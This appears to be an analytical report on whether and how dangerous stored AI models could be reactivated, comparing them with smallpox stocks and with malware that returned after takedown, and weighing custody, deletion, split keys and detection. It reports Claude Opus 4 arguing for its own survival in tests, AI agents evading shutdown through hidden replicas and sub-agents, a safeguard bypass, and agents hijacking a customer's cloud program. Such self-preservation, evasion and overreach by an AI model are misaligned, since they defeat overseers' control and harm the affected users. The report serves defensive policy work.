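A closed frontier model that only a few organisations hold and nobody has leaked is the most similar to the smallpox stocks. Its custodians can restrict access, require permission for experiments and let outsiders inspect their precautions. They can also destroy their copies, which might reduce the risk of reactivation. The considerations in the smallpox debate, including accidents, theft, the value of research and the possibility of hidden stocks, also apply to such a model, although hidden copies of a model would be much harder to find.

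The smallpox debate also shows that custodians may resist destroying what they hold. TWN, the news service of the Third World Network, reported that Russia and the United States, which hold the virus, were the strongest opponents of destruction when the Assembly debated it in 2014. They may have been right about the research, but they were also the countries that would have had to give up their stocks. An AI company deciding whether to delete its own model would have a similar conflict of interest, along with a commercial one.

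The comparison holds only while the custodians control every copy. If someone steals the file from one of them and posts it online, the model is more like the old influenza strains of 1976, except that anyone can make a perfect copy at home.

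## Malware that returned after being shut down

Malware has returned after it seemed to have been shut down far more often than stored biological viruses have, and its returns are better documented because researchers can count infected machines and compare versions of the code. Anyone can also copy malware exactly at almost no cost, which is true of a stored AI model but not of smallpox.

Most of the cases below involve botnets, which are groups of infected computers or household devices controlled through command servers. The criminals who run these servers use the devices to send spam, steal passwords or flood websites with traffic until the sites fail. Police usually target the command servers. They either seize the machines or take over the internet addresses that infected devices contact and redirect the traffic to their own server, called a sinkhole. The sinkhole records which devices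 make contact and sends them no harmful commands.

A takedown like this can cut criminals off from hundreds of thousands of devices in a day, but it usually leaves the malware on them. The operators may also still be free and have their source code. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) explains that the infected machines then wait for the attackers to find a way to reconnect to them, which happens fairly regularly.

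### Operators who rebuild

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details and became a service that sold other criminals access to infected computers. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of its several hundred servers and redirected the infected computers to police servers, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) adds that in April the police used this access to uninstall Emotet from those computers.

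This takedown was unusually thorough because it removed the infections as well as the servers. After the January operation, the security company Arete predicted in *Good Europol Hunting* that Emotet would be out of action for at least five to six weeks. Emotet was inactive for almost ten months, until November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of it on computers TrickBot already controlled. TrickBot had survived a takedown of its own, after which Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted over 140,000 further victims in 149 countries.

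The police had removed Emotet's running copies but not the stored code. ITPro's *Emotet infrastructure has almost doubled since resurgence was confirmed* (2021) cites researchers who thought it highly likely that the new operators had the original source code. An expert quoted in HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* concluded that the takedown had not stopped criminals from obtaining the program that builds new copies.

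The new Emotet was much smaller at first. *Emotet Redux* (2022), from Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, found that its command servers came back in November but the number of infected machines did not grow noticeably until mid-January. By early March, the count had reached about 130,000 machines in 179 countries, equal to 8% of the 1.6 million infected before the takedown. The earlier total covers a longer period, so the real difference in size was probably smaller.

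Lumma Stealer, a password-stealing program that criminals can rent, recovered much faster. In May 2025, Microsoft and police forces in several countries blocked 2,300 of its web domains and took over the control panel its operators used to sell access, according to SecurityWeek's *Lumma Stealer Malware Returns After Takedown Attempt*. The operators said that someone had wiped their central server remotely but that the police had not seized it, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Lumma infostealer returns after May police crackdown*.

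Police disrupted the malware services Lumma and DanaBot in May 2025. The security company Trend Micro saw Lumma's infrastructure start to grow again within weeks. The number of Trend Micro customer accounts that Lumma targeted dipped slightly in May and returned to its usual level during June and July. DanaBot took about six months to reappear.

One likely reason for the difference is that Emotet's operators had lost their infected machines as well as their servers, and had to build a new botnet from computers that TrickBot controlled. A takedown that fails to end a threat can still prevent many months of harm.

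### Code that anyone can reuse

Mirai infected routers, cameras and video recorders, mostly by trying common factory-set passwords, and used them to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) tracks it from August 2016 to February 2017. Its source code appeared on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016. Nobody had shut Mirai down by then, but once other people had the code, stopping the original operators would no longer stop the malware.

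Other people began using the code almost immediately, and by mid-October newer botnets had overtaken the original. On 21 October, three weeks after the release, one of them attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and many other sites. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure, although one operator may have run more than one group. Liu and Wang (2018) analysed more than 32,000 samples of the malware in *Tracking Mirai variants*.

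These operators did not need to improve the code to infect many devices. The group that attacked Dyn was apparently the largest, judging by how often infected devices looked up its servers' addresses, but the researchers saw no sign that its malware changed over time. Another group, which repeatedly added new passwords for its malware to try, ranked only 19th of the 33 groups.

After the release of Mirai's source code, the number of operators grew faster than the number of infected devices. Mirai had infected 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016, before the release. The total exceeded that range only briefly, reaching 600,000 in late November after one group found a new way to infect home routers. The groups were competing for the same poorly protected devices, and Mirai removed rival malware from the devices it infected.

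Evidence from the Mirai malware suggests that the simple model of risk, in which twice as many restarts cause twice as much harm, overestimates the harm when the restarted copies compete for the same victims or hardware.

### Infections that nobody removes

Conficker began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008. Microsoft had already released a fix, but a third of machines still lacked it in January 2009. The infected machines contacted a new list of web addresses each day for instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, registered or blocked those addresses before the attackers could use them.

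The group mostly cut the attackers off, but small errors on two occasions in March 2009 let them update some of the infected machines. In April the updated machines began to advertise fake antivirus software, which nearly a million people bought. The attackers later abandoned the botnet, but more than five million computers were still infected at the start of 2011.

With the attackers gone, the number of infections depended mainly on how quickly people cleaned or replaced their computers. Asghari and colleagues measured infections in 62 countries, using almost six years of sinkhole records. They used the average number of addresses seen per hour because some internet providers give each customer a new address every day, and a weekly count would have counted the same machine several times.

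After the peak, which most countries reached around the end of 2010, the number of infected machines fell roughly as

bots(t) = H e^(−γt)

where H is the number at the peak, t is the number of weeks since then and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median value of γ was 0.009, which means that infections fell by 37% a year.

| Country's rate of decline | Fall per year | Time to halve | Time to fall by 99% |
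|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 23% | 2.7 years | 18 years |
| Median | 37% | 1.5 years | 10 years |
| Fast | over 50% | under 1 year | under 7 years |

The last two columns are calculated from the formula, assuming each rate stays constant. At the median rate, five million infections in January 2011 would have fallen to about 900,000 by September 2014, when the data end. This fits what Asghari and colleagues found, that nearly a million machines remained infected.

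Mozi, a botnet of routers, cameras and similar devices, has survived because it has no central command server. Infected devices pass instructions and copies of the malware to each other. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its authors or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that removed the malware from devices, and many people considered Mozi dead.

*MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, nevertheless reports an average of 12,501 infected devices a day during ten months of monitoring that began in 2025. An earlier study found about 17,000 in 2022. The malware no longer seems to be changing, and the newest flaw it exploits dates from 2022.

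Half of Mozi infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, and the average was two days. For the number of infected devices to stay stable, each one must infect roughly one other every two days. In the simple model of risk, this means the rate g at which copies start new copies is about equal to the rate d at which they disappear. Mozi can therefore persist without an operator and without any single infection lasting long.

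The Mozi botnet needs a steady supply of vulnerable devices. In September 2025, the number of infected devices at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues suspect people had connected old equipment. They also think Mozi's operators could revive the botnet, since the devices still circulate the original instructions, including one to contact a website that is now offline.

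### An off switch that some machines cannot reach

WannaCry spread among Windows computers in May 2017, encrypted people's files and demanded payment to restore them. Guan and colleagues write that it infected hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service.

WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address before it encrypted anything, and it stopped if it got an answer. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address on the first day of the outbreak, which greatly slowed the spread. But this did not remove the malware or fix the flaw it exploited. A copy on a network that could not reach the address, such as an isolated factory network, would still run. Other people released versions without the check.

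In August 2018, 15 months after the original outbreak, a WannaCry variant halted production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. The company had connected a new machine to its network without first confirming that it was free of malware. The incident was much smaller than the 2017 outbreak, but a copy that had been inactive since the machine arrived became dangerous as soon as the company connected the machine.

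### What reduced the harm

The most effective measures required no action from victims. Emotet spread mainly through Word and Excel files containing macros, small programs that run inside a document. In July 2022 Microsoft began blocking macros by default in files from the internet. WeLiveSecurity's *What's up with Emotet* (2023) reports that infections then dropped sharply.

Emotet's operators resumed their attacks in November 2022 after a four-month break, and researchers saw hundreds of thousands of attempted infections a day, according to ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus*. In March 2023 the operators tried three different campaigns, each smaller than the last, and by July Emotet had been quiet for about three months. According to WeLiveSecurity, the most likely explanation is that they had not found a new way to infect people that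 worked as well as the old one, but there were also rumours that they had sold part of the botnet.

Automatic updates also helped against Mirai. The German telephone company Deutsche Telekom could repair its customers' routers remotely, and Antonakakis and colleagues think this best explains why infections fell after the November peak. Some network operators probably acted as well. Between September 2016 and February 2017, infections on Telefónica's Colombian network fell by 98.5%, or more than 38,000 devices.

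Campaigns that asked people to clean their own computers did much less. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had centres that worked with internet providers to warn customers about infections and help remove the malware. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries got rid of Conficker faster than others. So few countries had such centres that the comparison could have missed a modest effect, but it rules out a large one. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were infected again soon after a clean-up.

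Replacing old computers probably reduced Conficker infections, but slowly. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main systems it infected. Owners of infected computers were apparently less likely than average to upgrade. Providers may also have given these infections low priority because the attackers no longer controlled them. That would have been a mistake, since 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more recent and serious threat, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6% in a day-by-day comparison, which reduces errors from changing addresses.

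Sinkholes prevented harm as long as someone maintained them. The Conficker Working Group at first had to block 250 new addresses a day, and a later version of the malware raised that to 50,000. A missed address could have returned control of the machines to the attackers. Asghari and colleagues recommend long-term support for sinkholes because clean-up can take many years.

Arrests and public exposure had mixed results. Police arrested several people connected with Conficker's fake antivirus software in 2011, but infections were already falling and kept falling at much the same rate. Exposure seems to have hurt Lumma more than the seizure of its domains did. In autumn 2025 somebody published the identities of its alleged core members, and Trend Micro saw a marked decline in activity, though activity began to rise again in the week of 20 October. Many customers moved to rival services, so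 the total harm from stolen passwords probably fell by less than Lumma's activity did. In the simple model, the harm from these rivals is part of the baseline harm, H₀.

### How well the comparison fits AI models

These cases can show how a threat returns once somebody wants to bring it back, but they cannot be used to estimate λ, the reactivation rate of stored AI models. They are well known partly because the malware came back, and a fair estimate would also have to count the takedowns after which nothing returned. Emotet's operators kept their code to commit crimes, whereas most people who store open-weight models have no harmful purpose, so a stored copy of Emotet is much more likely to cause harm than a typical weights file.

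Mirai is the closest match for an open-weight model because in both cases the original developer cannot recall the copies, and people can use them without being able to build anything similar. Arete describes an FBI notice about a recent example, ARTEX, an open-source program that uses a language model to test networks for weaknesses. Its developer removed it from the code-sharing website GitHub, but attackers still have copies.

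ARTEX is a harness, not a model, and weights are harder to use than code like Mirai's. Mirai ran on cheap cameras, and each device it infected added to the attacker's resources at almost no cost. Few such devices can run a capable model at a useful speed. An AI botnet could instead have a few machines with GPUs direct many weaker devices, as the worm that Guan and colleagues built did. But each of those GPUs would then be a valuable target for defenders, much like a command server.

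A closed model resembles a command server in that its users depend on the developer's computers, so they all lose access at once when the developer switches the service off. Shutting down the service can work better than seizing Emotet's servers did, because users have no copy of the model and the developer is normally a known company that must obey court orders. But if the developer keeps the weights, it can restart the service, and anyone who steals them can start another. In this respect, the archived weights are like the source code that survived Emotet's takedown.

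Text agents, which rely on someone else's model, are more like Lumma. Their provider can cut them off, much as Microsoft blocked Lumma's domains, but an operator who still has an agent's files can move it to another provider.

Conficker is a weaker analogy for a stored model, because its code kept running on machines that had lost contact with its operators. An AI model running on somebody's computer would use far more memory and electricity than Conficker did, so the owner might notice it sooner. A sinkhole cannot detect a weights file that is only stored, because the file makes no network connections. Conficker's clean-up rate is therefore a poor estimate of how quickly people would delete stored models, but it shows that owners can overlook unwanted software for years.

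WannaCry illustrates a problem for any off switch that depends on a signal. A developer could supply an AI model with software that checks an online list of withdrawn models before the model starts. This would stop honest users who are connected to the internet, but it might not stop someone who runs the model offline, removes the check or restores a backup made before the check was added. Software that refuses to start the model without receiving permission would handle offline use better, but someone who controls both the weights and the software could still remove that check.

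The largest difference between this malware and AI is that AI can adapt. WannaCry and Conficker each had a fixed set of ways to get into a computer, so installing the right patches stopped them from spreading. The worm built by Guan and colleagues could plan a different attack for each machine. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after its language model had finished training, because it could read new security advisories. A stored model may therefore be able to use flaws discovered long after it was stored, whereas abandoned malware such as Mozi keeps trying the same ones.

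This makes fixing flaws after an attack less reliable against AI than against earlier malware. A fix for the flaw WannaCry exploited had been available for months before the outbreak, but many organisations still hadn't installed it. An AI-driven worm might start exploiting a flaw within days of its publication. Guan and colleagues' results come from a deliberately weak network, but they support two of the defences the researchers propose: dividing networks so that one infected machine cannot reach all the others, and using similar AI agents to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

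## Who holds stored models, and whether they can be locked up or deleted

Patching software and dividing networks limit the harm after someone restarts a dangerous model. Locking up or deleting the stored files can prevent the restart, but only some holders are able or willing to do it. A developer can do this with its own archive, but nobody can do it with every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Companies also won't secure agents they have forgotten about.

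### Developers' archives

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any model it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons, including that some users value particular old models and that researchers can still learn from them. Another reason, which the company calls its most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

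The remaining reason is safety. Anthropic hopes that models will resist retirement less if it does not destroy them. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but misbehaved when the scenario left it no ethical option. Anthropic's hope is plausible, but the announcement reports no test of it, and a promise of storage can only influence a model that knows about it. A model with harmful long-term goals might even see guaranteed storage as a second chance to pursue them.

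Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use, and stores the transcript with the weights. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the whole process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Anthropic calls preservation a "low-cost first step", and disk space is cheap. But the announcement does not discuss the cost of guarding the files, and it makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each keep one dangerous model for 20 years, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of losing it to a thief. The chance of at least one theft is 39%. A theft in the twentieth year would matter less for hacking than one in the first, though perhaps no less for biological weapons. The promise also does not specify who would get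 the weights if Anthropic went out of business.

Other laboratories do not seem to have made the same promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called Anthropic's promise a step beyond anything he had seen elsewhere. Other laboratories may still have their old models, since a developer can keep them without announcing it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post wanted Anthropic to restart old models from time to time, to better satisfy their desire for self-preservation. That would make storage less secure, because each restart puts usable weights back on a working machine.

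### How well developers guard their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, is the usual standard for judging how well weights are protected from theft. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed the ways an attacker could steal weights, and defined five security levels (SL) by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
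|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whoever is vulnerable |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND concentrates on weights because a thief who has them can skip the most expensive work. The thief would still have to work out the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and pay for hardware to run it. Weights have already leaked for at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two. RAND's report cites a Meta model that leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company confirmed in January 2024.

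No public audit seems to rate today's laboratories against these levels, so the available ratings are outsiders' opinions and companies' own targets. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, put frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026. It also described a reported breach in April, in which unauthorised people used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. The breach suggests that SL3 is a generous rating, although using a model is not the same as copying its weights. The blog ailabwatch rated OpenAI's security plans SL2 or slightly better.

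According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's published security target is about SL2 for models that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company recommends SL3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for one that could automate it, but SL4 only if the whole industry adopts it together. The cyber target looks low, because Google DeepMind says such a model might interest well-resourced states, and SL2 is not meant to stop states. The company gives harm to innovation as a reason against stricter security.

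Most companies' plans at least mention weight security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it as common to twelve companies' policies, and according to a later RAND report, most frontier developers may already follow the practices of the lower security levels. However, companies differ widely in their general attitude to safety. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, although the grades cover much more than weight security.

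Whether anyone can reach the top level, SL5, is disputed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn it into detailed requirements. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider security against superpowers implausible, arguing that it could take years and would force companies to dismiss or isolate many foreign researchers. They would settle for stopping well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders.

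That objection applies mainly to a company working on its newest models. RAND similarly assumes that a model must be online almost all the time to serve customers, which limits how far its developer can isolate it. A retired model has no customers, so its developer can encrypt the weights, put them on drives with no network connection, keep the key in another building and give only a few people access to either. A stored copy could be much safer than the same model was in service, if the developer also deletes the old copies from its working servers.

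### Withdrawing a model without destroying it

When a company or government says that it has withdrawn a model, it may have done any of three things.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ending access | The developer's own service | The developer's weights and all outside copies |
| Withdrawing from the market | Commercial supply of the model | The same, including copies people have already downloaded |
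| Destroying the weights | Any restart from those files | Copies that nobody found |

Withdrawing a model can change little beyond who has access to it, as the events of June 2026 show. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards on Mythos 5. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as too minor to justify "recalling a commercial model".

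Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks risky ones, and that it stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to the models on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Neither statement mentions the weights, but they must have survived, because nobody could have retrained a frontier model in that time.

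The order kept certain people from using the models, as the government wanted. It would not have stopped a thief who already had the weights, or a rogue program inside the company. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". Either side could end it quickly, because a developer that keeps the weights can easily switch a model off and on again.

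European law also regulates the supply of models rather than their storage. Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also ask for other safety measures if an evaluation raises serious concern about a risk to the whole Union. The provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

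The European Commission's *Article 3* does not require anyone to destroy weights. Its definitions were written for AI systems, not for the models inside them. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall means getting a system back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer that stopped supplying a model but kept the file in its archive would apparently satisfy a request for either withdrawal or recall.

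The Act's definition of making a model available, given in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, covers free supply as long as it is part of a commercial activity. So the Commission could ask a company to take down its open-weight model, but the company could not retrieve copies people had already made.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer cannot recall a model once someone has downloaded it, because the download is a complete copy that works offline and without the original. Users also make new versions by compressing the model, training it further or merging it with others. A search for the original file would miss these versions, since even slight changes to the weights produce a different file.

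In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that do not disclose where it came from (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had spent seven months investigating American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

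How long it would take to remove these models is less clear than the headlines suggested. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported a warning that it would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In their foreword, the committee chairs draw those figures from the experience with Chinese telephone equipment, for which Congress funded a $5 billion replacement programme. They expect AI to follow the same pattern, but write that replacing the models' derivatives "can take months of work". Months is the better estimate for one company that knows what it uses. Finding every product that contains a derivative could take much longer, and even after a complete replacement, an engineer's old backup could still contain the model.

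Hubs such as Hugging Face can remove a file, ask users to identify themselves before downloading it, or stop recommending it. These measures work best in the first hours, before many people have copied the file. Licences can forbid harmful uses or require large companies to make a separate agreement, as some Chinese developers' new licences do. Such terms give a developer grounds to sue an identifiable business, but criminals will ignore them. Regulators can still ban companies from selling the model or hosting it for customers, which reduces ordinary use and removes some of the cheapest ways to run it.

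The last good opportunity to lock up a model is before its weights go online. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and uploaded its full weights on 27 July, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. During those 11 days, the Chinese government could have kept the weights from the public by ordering one company not to publish them. The government now appears to be moving towards stricter control of some open releases. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

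RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies of a model once its weights are public. That is right about custody, because locking up one copy would not keep the weights from anyone. But a hospital that runs a public model still has to protect its patients' records and the model's permissions.

### Agents that nobody remembers

Some copies survive because their owners mistakenly think they have shut everything down. A modern agent can start sub-agents and give them parts of a task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an Australian report (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes how sub-agents can keep working unseen after someone stops the agent that supervised them. In the extreme case, agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown would form what the report calls a "shadow population" of instances that the organisation believes it has decommissioned but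 that still use its resources and act in its name.

Ordinary mistakes can leave part of an agent running. Suppose a shop ends a trial of an agent that reorders stock. An employee closes the agent's chat window and cancels its web page, but a scheduled task still starts a sub-agent every Monday, with a password that still works.

Revoking an AI agent's access may not keep it out permanently. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes this step, which ends the agent's current session, from removing its identity. An agent with a revoked session may still be on the organisation's list of trusted users, and the paper calls this "a dormant but persistent threat". Full removal means deleting the identity from the central directory, cancelling every credential that depends on it, and taking it off each system's list of permitted users.

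Reid and colleagues recommend that a supervising agent pass any shutdown order on to its sub-agents, and that every agent have a time limit. The time limit is more robust because it works even if the order never arrives. If a sub-agent stops unless its supervisor renews its permission each day, it can run for at most a day after losing its supervisor.

Retirement has received less attention than deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it as a gap for future research and names the steps: deleting or exporting data, revoking credentials, ending sub-agents and background tasks, releasing cloud resources and preserving evidence for audits. The order matters because an organisation that deletes the supervising agent first may lose the only record of which sub-agents that agent started. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper about what failed AI systems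 leave behind, criticises organisations for often treating withdrawal as the last step and argues for formal decommissioning procedures.

### Why deletion is hard to prove

A developer can prove that a particular drive no longer holds a model. An inspector disconnects the drive from everything else, fills it with random data and later reads the data back. If a 10 TB drive returns all 10 TB correctly, it has no room left for a 1 TB model, because random data cannot be compressed. This test cannot rule out copies on drives that the inspector never sees.

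Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem in testing AI agents. One example shows that an agent has an ability, but showing that it lacks the ability would require exhaustive tests, and the agent may be trying to hide it. Likewise, finding one copy of a model proves that it survives, but searching any number of drives without finding a copy doesn't prove that the model is gone.

AI chips are easier to account for than copies of a model, because they have serial numbers and come from a few factories. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspectors to verify the destruction of obsolete chips, as inspectors do for chemical weapons. A developer's list of model copies would have to include checkpoints, compressed versions, backups and anything on cloud companies' computers. Fable 5, for example, was available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic.

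Encryption can let a developer disable copies of a model without finding them. If the developer encrypts the weights as soon as training ends and later destroys the key, every encrypted copy becomes useless, including forgotten backups. But the developer then has to prove that nobody copied the key, which is far easier to hide than the model. A typical key is 32 bytes long, about 30 billion times smaller than a 1 TB model. Special hardware can help by creating the key and blocking its export. The weights still have to be decrypted whenever the model runs, and a thief could copy them then unless the processor also protects its memory.

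An inspection that finds nothing makes a hidden copy less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a hidden copy exists, and would find it half the time if it did. After an inspection that finds nothing, the inspector's estimate should fall to 11%. If the inspector would find a copy 90% of the time, the estimate should fall to 2.4%. Good records from the start of training, few copies and strict limits on outgoing data all raise the chance of discovery, so a developer that wants to be believed when it deletes a model has to prepare years earlier.

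### Four policies for a dangerous model

The case for deletion is strongest when a few custodians hold every copy, no similar model exists and the danger is catastrophic. Few other measures protect against a future thief, a careless successor or a government that changes its mind. Deletion also suits a model that is dangerous because it resists control, since training the model again might not reproduce that tendency. However, deletion is irreversible, and it achieves much less once many copies exist outside the custodians' control.

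Strict custody, for which the smallpox repositories are the precedent, keeps the model available for research and defence. If a promise of preservation works as Anthropic hopes, models in service may also have less reason to resist retirement. But the risk continues for as long as the archive exists, and a custodian that benefits from the model will be tempted to put it back into service.

Splitting access among several parties prevents any single custodian from unlocking a stored model alone. The parties encrypt the weights and divide the key using a method called secret sharing. In its simplest form, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each party receives one other point on the line. Any two parties can draw the line and find the key. One party alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.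 More complicated curves allow other rules, such as requiring any three of five parties.

If each of five parties has a 5% chance a year of losing its share to a thief, and these thefts are independent, the chance that three or more lose theirs in the same year is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single custodian equally vulnerable to theft. Parties that use the same security software could all fail together, so the five might be the developer, two governments, a university and a court. They should also replace their shares regularly so that a thief cannot collect them over several years. But splitting protects only the stored copy. When three parties agree to run the model, they reassemble the weights on one system, and the weights' safety then depends on how well they guard that system.

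The case for publishing a model is strongest when equally capable open models already exist, because the extra risk is small. Publication lets independent researchers examine the model and lets people who depend on it use it without the developer's permission. It can also help defenders if criminals already have a leaked copy. The case is weak for a model that is still more dangerous than anything public. The House committees report that stripping the safeguards from an advanced open model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing, so a developer could not rely on them after release.

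| Policy | Suits a model that | Main weakness | Can the custodian reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Is catastrophic, rare and fully accounted for | Nobody can prove that no copy remains | No |
| Strict custody | Has real research value | The risk lasts as long as the archive | Yes |
| Split access | No single party should control | Does not protect the model while it runs | Yes |
| Publish | Adds little to existing open models | Anyone can misuse it, permanently | No |

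Because custody and split access are reversible, they are the better starting point for most dangerous models that have not leaked. A custodian can delete or publish later, when it knows more. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly value of keeping the model, V, exceeds the expected marginal harm:

V > λ(H − H₀)

If λ is 0.001 a year and the marginal harm is $10 billion, the archive would have to be worth more than $10 million a year to justify keeping it. If λ were 0.01, the threshold would be $100 million. For a model whose restart would do $250,000 of extra harm, the threshold would be $250 a year with λ at 0.001. If a restart could kill millions of people, no research programme is likely to justify keeping the archive unless λ is extremely small, and deletion becomes the better choice even though nobody can prove it is complete.

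The custodian should not make this calculation alone, because it has the same kind of conflict of interest as the countries that hold smallpox. A promise to preserve every model would be safer if it exempted those that fail an independent review, set a date for repeating the review, and named a successor to take over the keys if the company closes.

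## Detecting a reactivated model

A dormant copy gives defenders no signal, so almost every way of detecting a dangerous model works only after someone restarts it. Even then, no single organisation sees all the evidence. A cloud company can measure how hard a processor is working but seldom knows why the customer rented it, while the victim of an attack sees the intrusion but not the machine running the model.

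### Matching stored files

File matching can find a copy before anyone starts it. A company that stores other people's files can run each one through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters called a hash, and compare the result with a list of hashes of known dangerous models. With a modern function such as SHA-256, two different files practically never produce the same hash, so a match is reliable. Developers can also share the hashes safely, because nobody can rebuild the weights from them.

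A copy that somebody has compressed, encrypted or trained further will not match the original. Matching does work when the user adapts a model in one common way, leaving the original weights alone and saving the changes in a small separate file called an adapter. A host can also compare the names and dimensions of a model's layers, which usually stay the same after further training. But every model built to the same design shares them, so this kind of match is only a reason to look more closely.

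A match means more when few people may legitimately hold the file. Hardly anyone outside the developer should have a closed model's weights, so a match on an account with no known connection to the developer almost certainly means that the weights have leaked. For an open-weight model, a host might find thousands of lawful copies without learning which holder intends harm. In either case, the host can check only the disks it can read, so it would miss a copy on a disconnected portable drive.

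### Cloud workloads and customers

*A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, an online post by a cybersecurity specialist, includes "dormant failover replicas", hidden backup copies that a rogue AI would start if its main copies went down. The author describes this as a possibility and cites no evidence that it has happened. As a defence, the author suggests that cloud companies look for signs that someone is preparing or running a model without authorisation.

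Cloud companies can measure things such as a job's memory use and minute-by-minute processor activity without reading their customers' data. A machine that serves a language model typically loads many gigabytes into GPU memory, keeps them there for hours or days and computes in bursts as requests arrive. Training keeps the processors busy more steadily. These patterns can suggest that a customer is running a large model, but they do not show which model it is or whether its use is harmful. They are also common, because running models is one of the main reasons people rent GPUs.

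The proposal is more practical inside an AI developer than across the public cloud. The developer can list the models its staff are allowed to run and investigate anything else that looks like a model. A cloud provider has no such list because its customers do not ask permission to run a particular model.

Cloud companies can also check who their customers are. According to the threat matrix, AI agents have consistently failed identity checks and could not complete complicated financial tasks from start to finish. That finding relies on tests from 2025, and today's agents are more capable. An AI could also get a person to help. The threat matrix cites an early test in which agents hired workers on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. People who restart a model themselves can show their own documents.

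An identity check does not stop an intruder who takes over the account or machine of a customer who has already passed it. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they hijacked a program that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal.

### Ten illicit rentals in a million

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose customers rent GPUs a million times a year, and ten of those rentals are used to run illicitly restarted models. Suppose also that a test flags 99% of the illicit rentals and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will raise about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be real. At half an hour per alarm, checking them all would take about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work.

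The general rule is

odds after an alarm = odds before × (sensitivity ÷ false-alarm rate)

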